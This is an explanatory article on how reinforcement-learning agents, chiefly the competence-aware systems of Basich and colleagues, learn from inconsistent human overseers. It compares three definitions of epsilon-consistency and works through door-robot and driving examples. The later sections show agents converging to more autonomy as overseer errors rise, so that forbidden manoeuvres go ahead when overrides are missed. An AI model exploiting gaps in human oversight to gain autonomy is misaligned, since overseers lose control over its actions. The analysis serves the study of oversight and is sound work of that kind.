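# Inconsistent human feedback in reinforcement learning: epsilon-consistency and how much error an agent can tolerate

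## How an agent learns from an overseer's answers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. In many applications a person, the overseer, supplies part of what the agent learns from by rating its actions, comparing its outputs, or approving and refusing what it proposes to do. The overseer may answer the same question differently on different occasions, even though nothing relevant has changed, because they lose attention, press the wrong button, or face a close case. Some researchers handle this by assuming that the overseer is "epsilon-consistent", meaning consistent except for an amount of noise bounded by a number, epsilon (ε). The assumption appears in research on robots and vehicles that work partly alone and partly with a person's help, where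 the overseer's answers affect what the machine may do without asking.

### States, actions and policies

A robot that delivers packages around an office building is always in some *state*, which might record its location, whether there is a door ahead and whether that door is open. It chooses an *action*, such as driving on or opening the door, and the action leads to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. The usual formal description is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists its parts: the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a *reward*, which is one number for each step. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the agent aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

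When the task is to reach a goal, researchers often replace rewards with costs, such as time, battery charge or inconvenience to a person, and look for the policy with the lowest expected total. A policy's expected cost from a given state is the cost of the next step plus the average expected cost from the states that may follow.

An agent that already knows the probabilities and costs can plan, which means working out a good policy before it acts. Reinforcement learning is for agents that lack some of this information and must act to get it.

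### What a person's answers can teach

An overseer can rate an agent's actions, and the simplest way to use the ratings is to treat them as the reward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, describes an early algorithm that did this, counting the overseer's praise as +0.5, criticism as −0.5 and silence as zero. The algorithm learned useful policies from consistent feedback and worse ones when the feedback became inconsistent.

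Other methods build the trainer's mistakes into the arithmetic. One is Advise, which another survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), explains: the trainer labels actions "right" or "wrong", and the designers assume that each label is correct with a fixed probability C. If the "right" labels for an action outnumber the "wrong" ones by Δ, the probability that the action is good comes out as

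C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, a lead of one label gives a probability of 0.8, and a lead of two gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. With C = 0.5, the labels are coin flips, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many the agent receives.

An overseer can also say which of two behaviours is better without rating either. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) calls this relative feedback, as opposed to absolute feedback on a single action or behaviour. Relative feedback is the common method for training language models on human judgements. The prompt serves as the state and the response as the action, and, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes, the training procedure infers a hidden score for each response from many pairwise comparisons. But a single comparison doesn't show whether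 either behaviour is acceptable. An overseer may prefer a gentle shove at a glass door to a hard one even if the robot shouldn't shove the door at all.

Learning whether an action is permitted is a different task, and it matters most for what follows. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) is a clear early example. A person watched an agent play Atari games for four and a half hours and blocked any action about to cause an outcome that the researchers had declared catastrophic (in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level). The researchers trained a classifier on the recorded states and actions, each labelled as blocked or not blocked, to take over the person's job. The agent then caused no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and its death rate in Road Runner fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001. A large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh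 a low rating, but not a block. Saunders and colleagues separate sub-optimal actions from catastrophic ones. For example, a car may drive slowly while it learns, but it may not hit pedestrians.

### Competence-aware systems

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a competence-aware system, an agent that plans its actions together with how much human involvement each one will have. Each form of involvement is a *level of autonomy*, and the paper's main example has four.

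| Level of autonomy | What the overseer does | What the agent can hear back |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Performs the action | Nothing |
| Approval first | Answers before the agent acts | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised | Watches, ready to take over | Override or no feedback |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | Nothing |

The four *feedback signals* are approval, disapproval, override and no feedback. "No feedback" is a signal because silence from someone who is watching carries information; Metz and colleagues note that designers can read it as agreement. The levels differ slightly in the later journal article, *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), in which a person who happens to be present can override the agent at the unsupervised level too.

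A *query* is a situation and a proposed action that the agent puts to the overseer, either by asking outright or by acting under supervision. The situation includes the level at which the agent took its previous action, because a person who was already watching may be less inclined to override the agent than one who was not. Queries that differ only in that level therefore count as different queries.

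A table called the autonomy profile determines what the agent may do. For every state and action, it lists the levels of autonomy at which the agent is *permitted* to take that action. The planner considers only policies that use permitted levels. Some entries are fixed, such as a legal ban on autonomous driving in a school zone. Others are tentative, and the agent can add levels to them as it operates, but only if the overseer agrees. This rule is called gated exploration.

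Basich and colleagues illustrate the model with a robot that can open push doors but not pull doors. Their robot's description of a door omits which kind it is, which causes a separate problem, so we assume for now that the description includes it. When the robot comes to a door, it asks a person whether to open it. The person should approve at push doors and disapprove at pull doors.

At the beginning the robot has no information about how this person answers. It therefore keeps an estimate, the feedback profile, of the probability of each signal for each query, and updates the estimate as answers come in. How this changes the robot's behaviour is easiest to see with numbers. A driving simulation in the 2022 article charges 10 for human control, 2 for asking first, and a further 3 if the answer is disapproval. Put the same charges on the door robot, permit it only human control and approval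 first, and say that after a disapproval it hands the door over to the person. If the robot expects disapproval with probability x, then asking costs on average

2 + x(3 + 10) = 2 + 13x,

against 10 for handing the door over at once. (This ignores the cost of opening the door, and of any failed attempt at it.) With approval and disapproval equally likely at the start, asking costs 8.5, so the robot asks at every door. After enough answers x might settle near 0.2 for push doors and 0.8 for pull doors, because the overseer sometimes gets it wrong. Asking then costs 4.6 at a push door and 12.4 at a pull door. The robot goes on asking at the push doors and leaves the pull doors to the person without a question. The switch comes at x = 8/13, or about 0.62.

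In the 2022 article, Basich and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete model of its task, including costs, so the robot learns about its overseer rather than about doors. It learns which signal this person will give and in what state this person will leave things after taking control. In a companion paper, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), Basich, Svegliato and colleagues state that their work is for robots that plan with a model, as distinct from reinforcement learning. Competence-aware systems do borrow exploration from reinforcement learning. An agent that has never acted under supervision has no record of how often the overseer would step in, so now and then it has to try a level that looks promising to collect the answers.

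The first of these papers also tested the idea on a simulated campus, where a delivery robot had to get past doors and crosswalks. At each obstacle, the robot at first had to either ask for approval before acting or hand control to a person. When it repeated a single delivery, it asked for approval before 45.8 per cent of its actions in the opening episode. By episode 150 it had stopped asking, and it took 87.5 per cent of its actions unsupervised and left the other 12.5 per cent to a person. This large shift in responsibility was based on the overseer's earlier answers, so it matters how often those answers were right.

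### The correct answer and the answers given

In their 2022 article, Basich and colleagues define the correct answer with a *ground-truth feedback function*, a fixed rule that assigns exactly one correct signal to every query. For the door robot at the approval-first level, the rule gives approval for a push door and disapproval for a pull door. The rule depends on the features the overseer uses, which may differ from those in the robot's model. "Correct" means only that the signal matches this rule. If an overseer underrates the robot, the rule could give disapproval for doors the robot would handle well, and that disapproval would count as correct.

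The *feedback distribution* gives the probability that the overseer actually responds to each query with each signal. The robot's feedback profile is an estimate of this distribution. The robot sees samples from the distribution but never the ground truth.

Three numbers describe the accuracy and consistency of an overseer's answers to a given query. The correctness rate, p, is the probability that an answer matches the ground truth, and the error rate is e = 1 − p. The repeat-disagreement rate, d, is the probability that two answers to the same query differ when nothing has changed. All three can vary between queries, since an overseer may be nearly perfect on ordinary doors and poor on an unusual one.

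Suppose the robot stops at the same pull door ten times and each time asks whether to open it. The correct answer is disapproval.

| Asking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Correct? | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

Eight of the ten answers are correct, so the estimates are p = 0.8 and e = 0.2. The estimate of d is the fraction of pairs of answers that differ. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and 8 × 2 = 16 of these pair a "no" with a "yes", so the estimate is 16/45, or about 0.36. If p really is 0.8 and the answers are independent, the true value of d is 2pe = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, because two answers differ when one is right and the other wrong, in either order. A gap of this size is expected with only ten answers.

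If we swap every answer in the table, the overseer says "yes" eight times and "no" twice, so p drops to 0.2 while d stays the same. An overseer who wrongly says "yes" all ten times is perfectly consistent (d = 0) but never correct (p = 0). The robot can estimate d from its log of the overseer's answers, but to estimate p from that log it needs a further assumption, such as that the overseer is right more often than not.

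A stated noise level can also differ from the error rate, because some random answers are right by luck. In Basich and colleagues' simulations for *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, the overseer had a 5 per cent chance of answering at random, with all possible signals equally likely. If the possible signals are just approval and disapproval, half of the random answers are right, so e = 0.025, p = 0.975 and d is about 0.049. If they include all four signals, three in four random answers are wrong, so e = 0.0375.

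## Perfect consistency and three definitions of epsilon-consistency

The researchers who developed competence-aware systems defined epsilon-consistency in three ways between 2020 and 2022. They changed what epsilon bounds and reversed its direction, so a reliable overseer has a small epsilon in the earlier papers and a large one in the later papers. The door robot's overseer can satisfy two of the definitions perfectly while giving the wrong answer at every door.

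### Two answers to one query

Basich and colleagues introduced the assumption in May 2020, in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*. Suppose the agent puts the same query to the overseer twice, and the overseer has learned nothing new in between. The overseer is ε-consistent if the probability that the two answers differ is at most ε, where ε is above 0 and much smaller than 1. In terms of the repeat-disagreement rate, the condition is

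d ≤ ε.

We can call this the *pairwise* definition, since it compares one answer with another.

The words about new information exclude changes of mind that have a reason. If an overseer approves a heavy door on Monday, watches the robot scrape it, and refuses the same door on Tuesday, the refusal isn't noise and doesn't count as inconsistency. The same paper assumes that the overseer's answers come from a stationary distribution, so the probability of each signal for a given query stays fixed over time, though the overseer needn't know these probabilities. Each query therefore has a single value of p and a single value of d.

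The definition doesn't mention the right answer. Later in the paper, Basich and colleagues write that the assumption implicitly includes people responding appropriately to each situation, apart from some noise for human error. But d ≤ ε doesn't imply this, so if appropriate responses are part of the assumption, they have to be added as a second condition.

### "The same each time"

*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich and colleagues, July 2020) defines feedback as ε-consistent if, with probability at least 1 − ε, the overseer gives the same answer to a query each time the agent encounters it. Here too, ε stands for a small amount of noise. If the condition fails for every sufficiently small ε, the feedback is "inconsistent", though the paper gives no figure for "sufficiently small".

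Taken literally, "each time" refers to the whole record, so *all* the overseer's answers to a query must agree with probability at least 1 − ε. Suppose an overseer answers correctly with probability 0.99, and each answer is independent of the others. The chance that the first five answers are all correct is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. It falls to 0.941 with six answers and 0.37 with a hundred. (The chance that all the answers agree because all are wrong is negligible.) With ε = 0.05, this overseer would stop being consistent at the sixth answer, even though their error rate had not changed. The paper's main theoretical result concerns an agent that meets every query infinitely often, and in that setting no overseer with independent errors could satisfy the condition.

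The probability might instead range over queries. An overseer could then give the same answer every time for 95 doors out of 100 and toss a coin for the other five. The wording allows this reading because it refers to the feedback for "some" situation and action. But this reading conflicts with the result that the agent ends up with a confident prediction for *every* query, because the agent could never reach one for the five coin-toss doors.

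The proof sketch for that result shows what the researchers had in mind. Basich and colleagues infer from ε-consistency that, once the agent's model includes the features the overseer uses, one signal has probability at least 1 − ε for each query. In other words, the overseer has a usual answer to each query and gives it with at least that probability. If m is the probability of the most frequent signal, the condition is

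m ≥ 1 − ε.

We use this reading of the *same-each-time* definition below. The proof sketch doesn't require the most frequent signal to be correct.

The same ε sets a looser standard under the July paper's same-each-time definition than under the May paper's pairwise definition. An overseer who gives their usual answer with probability 0.95 satisfies the July definition with ε = 0.05. With two possible signals, two of their answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, because the slip can occur in either answer. To satisfy the May definition with ε = 0.05, they would have to give their usual answer with probability at least 0.974. For small ε, the July definition allows slips about twice as often as the May definition.

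### Matching the ground truth

In 2021, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, in *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, tied the definition to the correct answer. Their 2022 article repeats this version as its Definition 9, and Basich and colleagues published that article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. Write f(s, a) for the ground-truth signal for action a in situation s, and λ for the overseer's feedback distribution. The overseer is *perfectly consistent* if

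λ(f(s, a) | s, a) = 1 for every s and a,

and ε-consistent if

λ(f(s, a) | s, a) ≥ ε for every s and a,

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. The left-hand side is the correctness rate, so the *ground-truth* definition amounts to p ≥ ε on every query. A large ε is now good, and perfect consistency means p = 1.

This is stronger than the everyday phrase suggests, since it rules out the overseer who wrongly says "yes" all ten times.

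| Definition | Source | Condition | A reliable overseer has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Basich and colleagues, May 2020 | d ≤ ε | a small ε |
| Same each time | Basich and colleagues, July 2020 | m ≥ 1 − ε | a small ε |
| Ground truth | Basich and colleagues, 2021; Basich and colleagues, 2022 | p ≥ ε | a large ε |

The explanations around the formula didn't change when it did. In the 2021 paper, Basich and colleagues first explain ε-consistency as returning the same signal to the same query with probability at least ε, and only later give the formula, which includes the ground truth. The 2022 article introduces ε-consistency as how consistently the overseer gives the same feedback to the same query. Someone who read just these explanations would think ε-consistency requires only that the overseer agree with itself.

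Because the condition applies to every query, the worst one sets the number. An overseer who is right with probability 0.99 at 999 doors and 0.6 at one unusual door is only 0.6-consistent. The range of ε is also very wide. An overseer who gives the right answer once in a hundred times is 0.01-consistent, and the definition allows that. After stating it, Basich and colleagues write that they will assume an ε-consistent overseer from then on, and they attach no number. Without a number, the assumption excludes only overseers who never give the right answer to some query. (The 2020 papers at least required ε to be small.)

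Readers comparing experiments also have to check whether a larger ε means more or less consistency. The 2021 paper describes its simulated overseer as 0.95-consistent, although the noise is the same 5 per cent as in the July 2020 paper. In one passage of the 2022 article, Basich and colleagues describe their simulated people as perfectly consistent "up to some fixed noise ϵ", so a smaller value is again better. In the appendix, however, the overseer answers at random with probability 1 − ε, so a larger value is better.

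Lucky random answers again make these overseers better than their labels suggest. In the 2022 article, the random answers come from the signals possible at the current level of autonomy, and at the levels where the overseer can respond there are two. The correctness rate is therefore

p = ε + (1 − ε)/2.

An overseer with a stated consistency of 0.8 is right with probability 0.9, and one with a stated consistency of 0.6 is right with probability 0.8.

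### An overseer who is always wrong

Suppose a technician has wired the overseer's two buttons the wrong way round. The overseer makes the right decision every time, but the robot receives "no" at every push door and "yes" at every pull door.

The overseer always gives the same answer to the same query, so d = 0 and they satisfy the pairwise definition however small ε is. One signal has probability 1 for each query, so they also satisfy the same-each-time definition. But their answers are never correct, so p = 0 and they fail the ground-truth definition for every ε it allows.

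If this overseer presses the wrong button one time in twenty, the miswired panel sends the right answer only on those slips, so p = 0.05. The repeat-disagreement rate is 0.095, the same as for an overseer with a correctly wired panel who is right 95 per cent of the time. The table compares these overseers with two others, using ε = 0.1 for the two definitions in which a small ε is better and ε = 0.9 for the one in which a large ε is better. It assumes two possible signals and independent answers.

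| Overseer | p | d | Pairwise, ε = 0.1 | Same each time, ε = 0.1 | Ground truth, ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time | 0.95 | 0.095 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.18 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Miswired, with slips | 0.05 | 0.095 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Miswired, no slips | 0 | 0 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

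A high correctness rate guarantees a high rate of self-agreement. If p = 0.9, two independent answers are both right with probability 0.81, so they agree at least that often and d can't exceed 0.19, however many signals there are. The converse is false, since someone who always gives the same wrong answer has d = 0 and p = 0.

The ground-truth definition measures correctness only if we choose the ground truth f well. An answer is correct if it matches f, so we could choose f to be whatever the miswired panel sends. The always-wrong overseer would then be perfectly consistent, and the condition would reduce to the same-each-time definition with ε and 1 − ε exchanged. To avoid this, we have to fix f before looking at the answers, by a standard that doesn't depend on them. We could use the overseer's own considered judgement, which would count the miswired buttons as an error but not a settled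 false belief about what the robot can do. We could also use whether the robot can really open the door, which would count both as errors.

In the part of the article about adding missing features to the agent's model, Basich and colleagues address false beliefs by making a further assumption. They assume that the overseer gives consistent feedback and understands the agent well enough to prevent any action it can't perform successfully. They suggest training before deployment and standardised criteria for feedback to achieve this. These measures seem sensible, but they serve a different purpose from ε-consistency, because a person can hold a firm but mistaken view of what a robot can do and still give consistent feedback.

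The agent can't find the ground truth from its log either. In the 2021 and 2022 papers, the agent checks whether a set of answers could have come from an ε-consistent overseer by supposing that each signal in turn is correct and calculating how probable the answers would then be. This probability is always highest for the signal that the overseer gives most often, even if that signal is wrong. In the earlier example, the overseer answered "no" eight times and "yes" twice. If the overseer is right with probability 0.8, those answers are 4⁶ = 4,096 times as probable if "no" is correct as if "yes" is correct. With eight "yes" answers and two "no" answers, the same factor would point to "yes", even if the door were a pull door.

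### Converting disagreement into correctness

When there are two possible signals and the answers are independent, the earlier formula d = 2pe lets us convert between p and d exactly. In terms of p alone, it is

d = 2p(1 − p).

| p | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.02 | 0.095 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

An overseer who is right 90 per cent of the time contradicts themselves on 18 per cent of pairs, so a fairly accurate person can look quite unreliable when judged by disagreement. Lowering p from 0.6 to 0.5 raises d only from 0.48 to 0.50, so it is hard to tell a weak overseer from one who guesses at random by how often their answers conflict.

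We can also solve the equation for p:

p = (1 ± √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

With d = 0.10, the square root is about 0.894, so p is either 0.947 or 0.053. In both cases, the overseer gives their most frequent answer with probability 0.947. The ± sign appears because the equation doesn't determine whether that answer is right.

If we assume that p is above one half, only the larger solution remains, and the pairwise definition yields a version of the ground-truth definition, since d ≤ 0.10 then implies p ≥ 0.947. This also holds with more than two signals. In general, d is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the signals. For any given m, two answers agree most often when all the remaining probability is on one other signal. If the remainder is split among several signals, m has to be slightly higher to keep d at 0.10. With three signals and the remainder split evenly, m has to be 0.948.

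The conversion relies on the overseer's answers being independent. Basich and colleagues make the same assumption in the 2022 article when they prove that the agent's estimates converge. But a real overseer may remember what they said last time. If an overseer is right with probability 0.9 when they first see a door and always repeats that first answer, their d is zero. The formula then gives p = 1 or p = 0, and one of those is true for any single door. However, the overseer has settled on the wrong answer for about one door in ten, and asking again won't reveal the error.

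### When the most frequent answer is the true one

An agent that tallies the overseer's answers will tend to predict the most frequent signal as the tally grows. So it is useful to know when that signal must be correct.

If p is above one half, the right signal is more likely than any wrong one, because all the wrong signals together have a probability below one half. If p is one half or lower, all the errors could fall on the same wrong signal and make it at least as likely as the right one. One half is therefore the lowest threshold that works when we know nothing about how the errors are distributed.

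A lower threshold appears in the 2022 article. When Basich and colleagues define the states in which the agent may lack information, they assume that the overseer is ε-consistent with

ε > 1/|Σ|,

where |Σ| is the number of feedback signals. With three signals, the threshold is one third. Suppose the correct signal has probability 0.4, one wrong signal has probability 0.6, and the remaining signal never occurs. This overseer is 0.4-consistent, which is above one third, but an agent that follows the most frequent signal learns the wrong answer. More queries would only make it more confident.

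Basich and colleagues need the inequality for another purpose, and they don't claim that it makes the most frequent signal correct. They call a state *indiscriminate* if, for at least one action, the agent can't predict any signal with a probability above a chosen threshold. The threshold must be higher than 1/|Σ|, because the most frequent of |Σ| signals always has at least that probability, and with a lower threshold the agent would never flag a state. It must also be lower than ε, so that the agent doesn't flag a state in which the correct signal has its minimum probability. A suitable threshold therefore exists only if ε is greater than 1/|Σ|. In the example with three signals, the threshold could be 0.35. The wrong signal has a probability of 0.6, so the agent doesn't flag the state.

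The lower threshold is enough if the errors are spread evenly. Say there are k possible signals and each of the k − 1 wrong ones has probability (1 − p)/(k − 1). The correct signal is the most frequent when

p > (1 − p)/(k − 1),

which simplifies to p > 1/k. With three signals and p = 0.4, each wrong signal has probability 0.3, and the truth leads.

The paper's main example doesn't meet this condition. It has four signals, so 1/|Σ| is 0.25, but only two of them are possible at any level where the overseer can respond, so all the errors at a given level fall on one signal. Suppose the overseer disapproves of opening a certain pull door with probability 0.3 and approves with probability 0.7. These probabilities satisfy the inequality, since 0.3 is above 0.25, but the robot comes to expect approval at a door it can't open. The problem goes away if k is the number of signals possible at that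 level, because k is then 2 and the threshold is one half again.

The simulations in the 2022 article could not have exposed this problem. A simulated overseer's random answers split evenly between the two possible signals, so the correct signal is always more likely than the wrong one by ε. Even at ε = 0.1, far below any value Basich and colleagues report testing, the correct signal would have a probability of 0.55. A real person who has misunderstood a type of door would mostly err in the same direction.

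A good overall record doesn't rule this out, because p has to be above one half at each query, not just on average. Suppose nine in ten of a robot's queries concern ordinary doors, where the overseer is right with probability 0.97, and the rest concern an unusual kind of door, where the overseer is right with probability 0.3. The overseer is right about 90 per cent of the time overall, but the most frequent answer at the unusual doors is still the wrong one.

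## What a competence-aware system converges to

An agent that keeps collecting an overseer's answers will eventually predict them well, including the mistakes. Basich and colleagues prove that a competence-aware system then settles on the optimal form of human involvement for each action, given this overseer's answers. Their proofs don't use epsilon-consistency, so they apply equally to an overseer who tosses a coin and one who is nearly always right. They therefore don't establish whether the agent ends up doing what the overseer should have allowed.

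### Competence and level-optimality

In their 2022 article, Basich and colleagues define the agent's *competence* for an action as the level of autonomy with the lowest expected total cost, supposing that the agent knew the overseer's true feedback distribution. In symbols,

χ(s, a) = the level l that minimises q(s, (a, l); λ),

where λ is the overseer's feedback distribution and q is the expected cost of taking action a at level l in situation s and then acting as cheaply as possible.

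Competence here means a level of autonomy, not a degree of skill. In the earlier door robot example, the charge for asking for approval first was 4.6 at a push door and 12.4 at a pull door. The charge for handing the door to a human was 10 at either. If those are the only two levels available, the robot's competence is asking for approval first at push doors and handing over to a human at pull doors.

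An agent is *level-optimal* in a state if it acts at its competence in that state. The door robot became level-optimal at pull doors when it stopped asking about them. An agent can be level-optimal in some states but not others, so experiments report the percentage of states where it is level-optimal.

Competence describes the agent and the overseer together, because its definition depends on the overseer's answers. If an overseer wrongly believes that the robot can't open light push doors, and refuses every request to open one, the robot's competence at those doors is human control. Basich and colleagues accept that the system is only as competent as the overseer believes it to be. They define competence this way partly to avoid setting an arbitrary performance threshold for it. The definition doesn't always favour the highest level the overseer would allow, because someone who distrusts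 the robot may interrupt it so often at a high level that a lower level is more efficient.

The article's conclusion describes competence more loosely, as the optimal level "consistent with perfect human feedback". The formal definition assumes perfect *knowledge* of the feedback, which can itself be imperfect. For example, an agent can know that its overseer misses one override in five.

### Why the estimates settle

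The convergence argument has three steps. Proposition 3 of the article concerns the agent's estimate of how the overseer answers one query. It assumes that each answer is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. By the law of large numbers, the observed proportion of each kind of answer, such as disapproval, then approaches its true probability. If the true probability of disapproval is 0.8, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.04 after 100 answers and about 0.004 after 10,000.

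The estimate approaches the overseer's actual feedback rate. For the overseer who disapproved at one pull door with probability only 0.3, the estimate approaches 0.3 as reliably as it would have approached 1 with a perfect overseer.

Both parts of the assumption are necessary. An overseer who always repeats their first answer isn't giving independent draws. If the overseer's standards keep drifting, there is no single distribution for the estimate to approach. The agent must also match each answer to the right query, which is difficult if people respond to what they expect a robot to do next. The 2023 dissertation *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* extends the model to this proactive feedback.

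### When one more answer can't change the decision

The second step, Theorem 1, connects the estimates to decisions. Basich and colleagues use a quantity called the expected value of sample information, which is the amount the agent can expect to save by hearing one more answer before it chooses a level. Written for costs, it is

(lowest expected cost now) − (average lowest expected cost after one more answer),

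where the average covers the answers the overseer might give. (The article writes the formula with maxima, as one would for rewards.)

Suppose the door robot starts as if it had already received one approval and one disapproval. It estimates the probability of disapproval at one half, so asking costs 8.5. If the next answer is a "no", the estimate rises to two thirds and asking would cost 10.67, so the robot hands the door over instead, at a cost of 10. If the next answer is a "yes", the estimate falls to one third and asking costs 6.33. The two answers are equally likely, so the average cost after one answer is 8.17, which is 0.33 lower than before.

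Now suppose the robot has heard 100 answers at a push door and 20 of them were "no". Its estimate is about 0.21, and another "no" would raise it to only about 0.214. The robot would stop asking if the estimate passed 0.62, which would take 109 more "no" answers in a row. The next answer can't change the decision, so its expected value is zero.

By Theorem 1, this happens everywhere as long as no combination of situation, action and level is "starved", meaning that each keeps receiving answers indefinitely. In the limit, the agent is certain of the overseer's true distribution. No possible next answer would then change its estimate or its lowest-cost level, so hearing the answer would not reduce its cost. The article calls this condition λ-stationarity.

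The requirement that nothing be starved is hard to meet, because a sensible agent stops asking questions that don't seem worth asking. If the first three answers at a push door are all mistaken refusals, the robot's estimate is 0.8 and it hands the door over to the person. One "yes" would lower the estimate only to 0.67, which is still above the switching point, so the expected value of one more answer is already zero. If the robot stops exploring there, it leaves the door to the person for good. With an overseer who is right 80 per cent of the time, this would happen at about one push door in 125. A settled estimate makes the next answer worthless, but a few early mistakes can do the same, so the robot can't treat a worthless next answer as evidence that its estimate has settled.

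### Reaching the right level

An agent may know its overseer's habits and still not be allowed to use the most efficient level. Its autonomy profile might initially list only human control and acting with prior approval, and the agent adds levels through gated exploration, with the overseer's consent. The third step, Theorem 2, therefore assumes that the most efficient level is *reachable*. A chain of neighbouring levels must connect the agent's starting levels to that one, and the overseer must be willing to allow every level in the chain.

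This can fail in ordinary situations. An overseer might let the robot open light doors unsupervised but always refuse to stand and watch it. If the robot has to pass through the supervised level to get from asking for approval to acting unsupervised, it will never reach the unsupervised level, and the theorem doesn't apply.

If the right level is reachable and nothing is starved, the agent converges to level-optimality. Exploration gives it some chance of adding each reachable level, so over unlimited time it adds the right one. By Theorem 1, its estimates settle. (The printed proof cites Proposition 1 here, which must be a slip because that proposition is about something else.) The agent then stops exploring and uses the lowest-cost level that the profile allows. This level is its competence because its model of the overseer is now accurate.

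Basich and colleagues have the agent stop exploring when the expected value of another answer drops below a small threshold everywhere, which happens after finitely many answers. The estimates are then close to the truth but not exact, although the proof assumes they are. If two levels have nearly equal costs, the agent could still rank them in the wrong order. The theorem is therefore safest to read as a statement about the limit as the threshold approaches zero.

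### The theorems hold for bad overseers too

Basich and colleagues assume ε-consistency throughout, but their theorems don't depend on it. None of the three proofs includes the ground-truth feedback function or a minimum correctness rate. The ε in the proofs is a different quantity, the arbitrarily small positive number used to define a limit.

We can check this with a worse overseer. If the overseer tosses a coin at every door, the answers are still independent draws from a fixed distribution. The robot's estimate settles at one half, and the robot converges to whatever behavior minimizes its objective when half its requests fail. Asking comes to 8.5 against 10, so the robot will ask at every door forever. It is still level-optimal, even though it will get permission at pull doors half the time. The robot converges even faster with the overseer whose buttons are miswired, because that overseer's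 answers never vary.

Basich and colleagues come close to making this point. In discussing their assumptions, they emphasise that a system whose overseer's answers look random will still converge to its competence, "possibly a low competence". They were more direct in July 2020, when they wrote that their earlier convergence result "says nothing about the quality of the CAS's competence" (CAS stands for competence-aware system). In both places they were concerned with an agent that lacks features the overseer uses, which can make good answers look like noise, but the same point holds when the answers really are bad.

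### A worked example of a forbidden action

The charges in the 2022 driving simulation show how an overseer's errors can change what the agent converges to. Human control costs 10. Driving under supervision costs 1, plus 10 if the overseer overrides, because the person then has to complete the manoeuvre. Take a manoeuvre that the overseer should always override. If they do so with probability p, supervision costs on average

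1 + 10p.

This is a simplified illustration and rests on two assumptions. The more important one is that the agent's cost model leaves out whatever harm the manoeuvre does, so a missed override costs the agent nothing. We also exclude the unsupervised level. The article's definition of competence compares all levels, and in this simulation the unsupervised level carries no charge and no risk of an override, so it would win at every intersection. Yet in the appendix, Basich and colleagues give human control as the right level wherever the overseer would override or disapprove. To reconcile the two, we have to leave out levels that the overseer wouldn't allow. (Asking first, priced as for the door robot, costs 2 + 13p, which is always more than supervision.)

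| Overseer catches the manoeuvre (p) | Cost of supervision | Cost of human control | Agent's competence | Manoeuvres that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11 | 10 | Human control | None |
| 95% | 10.5 | 10 | Human control | None |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | Tie | None, or 1 in 10 |
| 80% | 9 | 10 | Supervised | 1 in 5 |
| 50% | 6 | 10 | Supervised | 1 in 2 |
| 0% | 1 | 10 | Supervised | All |

An agent with a perfect overseer learns that attempting the manoeuvre is a waste and hands over to the human. If the overseer is right only 80 per cent of the time, the agent keeps attempting the manoeuvre under supervision indefinitely, and one attempt in five goes ahead. The less the overseer catches, the less the agent loses by operating under supervision. Its "competence" rises from human control to supervised driving, although its driving hasn't changed.

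We saw in the previous section that the most frequent answer is correct whenever p is above one half, but here that isn't enough to make the agent hand over control. At p = 0.8, the agent has correctly learned to expect an override. It attempts the manoeuvre anyway because overrides aren't frequent or heavily penalized enough to make handing over the better choice.

A bound on the overseer's errors could prevent this. At these charges, the agent hands over if p is above 0.9, so an overseer who is ε-consistent in the ground-truth sense, with ε above 0.9, would be good enough. More generally, if human control costs h, supervision costs c and an override costs k, the agent hands over when

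p > (h − c)/k.

Raising the override charge from 10 to 20 lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.45. Whether an overseer is consistent enough therefore depends on the costs, and an ε that is adequate for one task can be too low for another.

Another remedy is to include the harm in the agent's model. If a missed override adds a cost of H, supervision at p = 0.8 costs 9 + 0.2H, and the agent hands over once H is above 5. With H above 9, it hands over however inattentive the overseer is, because an override costs 11 in total and a miss costs more than 10. But designers can only assign a cost to harms they know about. Basich and colleagues want human feedback partly to cover risks that the system can't detect or reason about, such as black ice that its sensors miss, and the model doesn't include H for those risks.

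### The driving simulations

Basich and colleagues tested convergence with a simulated car on a map of Amherst, Massachusetts. Intersections differed in their traffic, pedestrians and visibility, and roads were sometimes blocked. The overseer was a program with fixed rules, such as overriding a left turn if there was a pedestrian and more than two other vehicles. Every episode had a random start and destination.

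They repeated the experiment with four overseers. Three had fixed consistencies of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the fourth started at 0.6 and improved by 0.1 each episode, to imitate a person who is getting to know the car. In all four cases the agent achieved 100 per cent level-optimality over the states it could reach. With the overseer at 0.8, it needed roughly twice as many signals as with those at 0.9 and 1.0.

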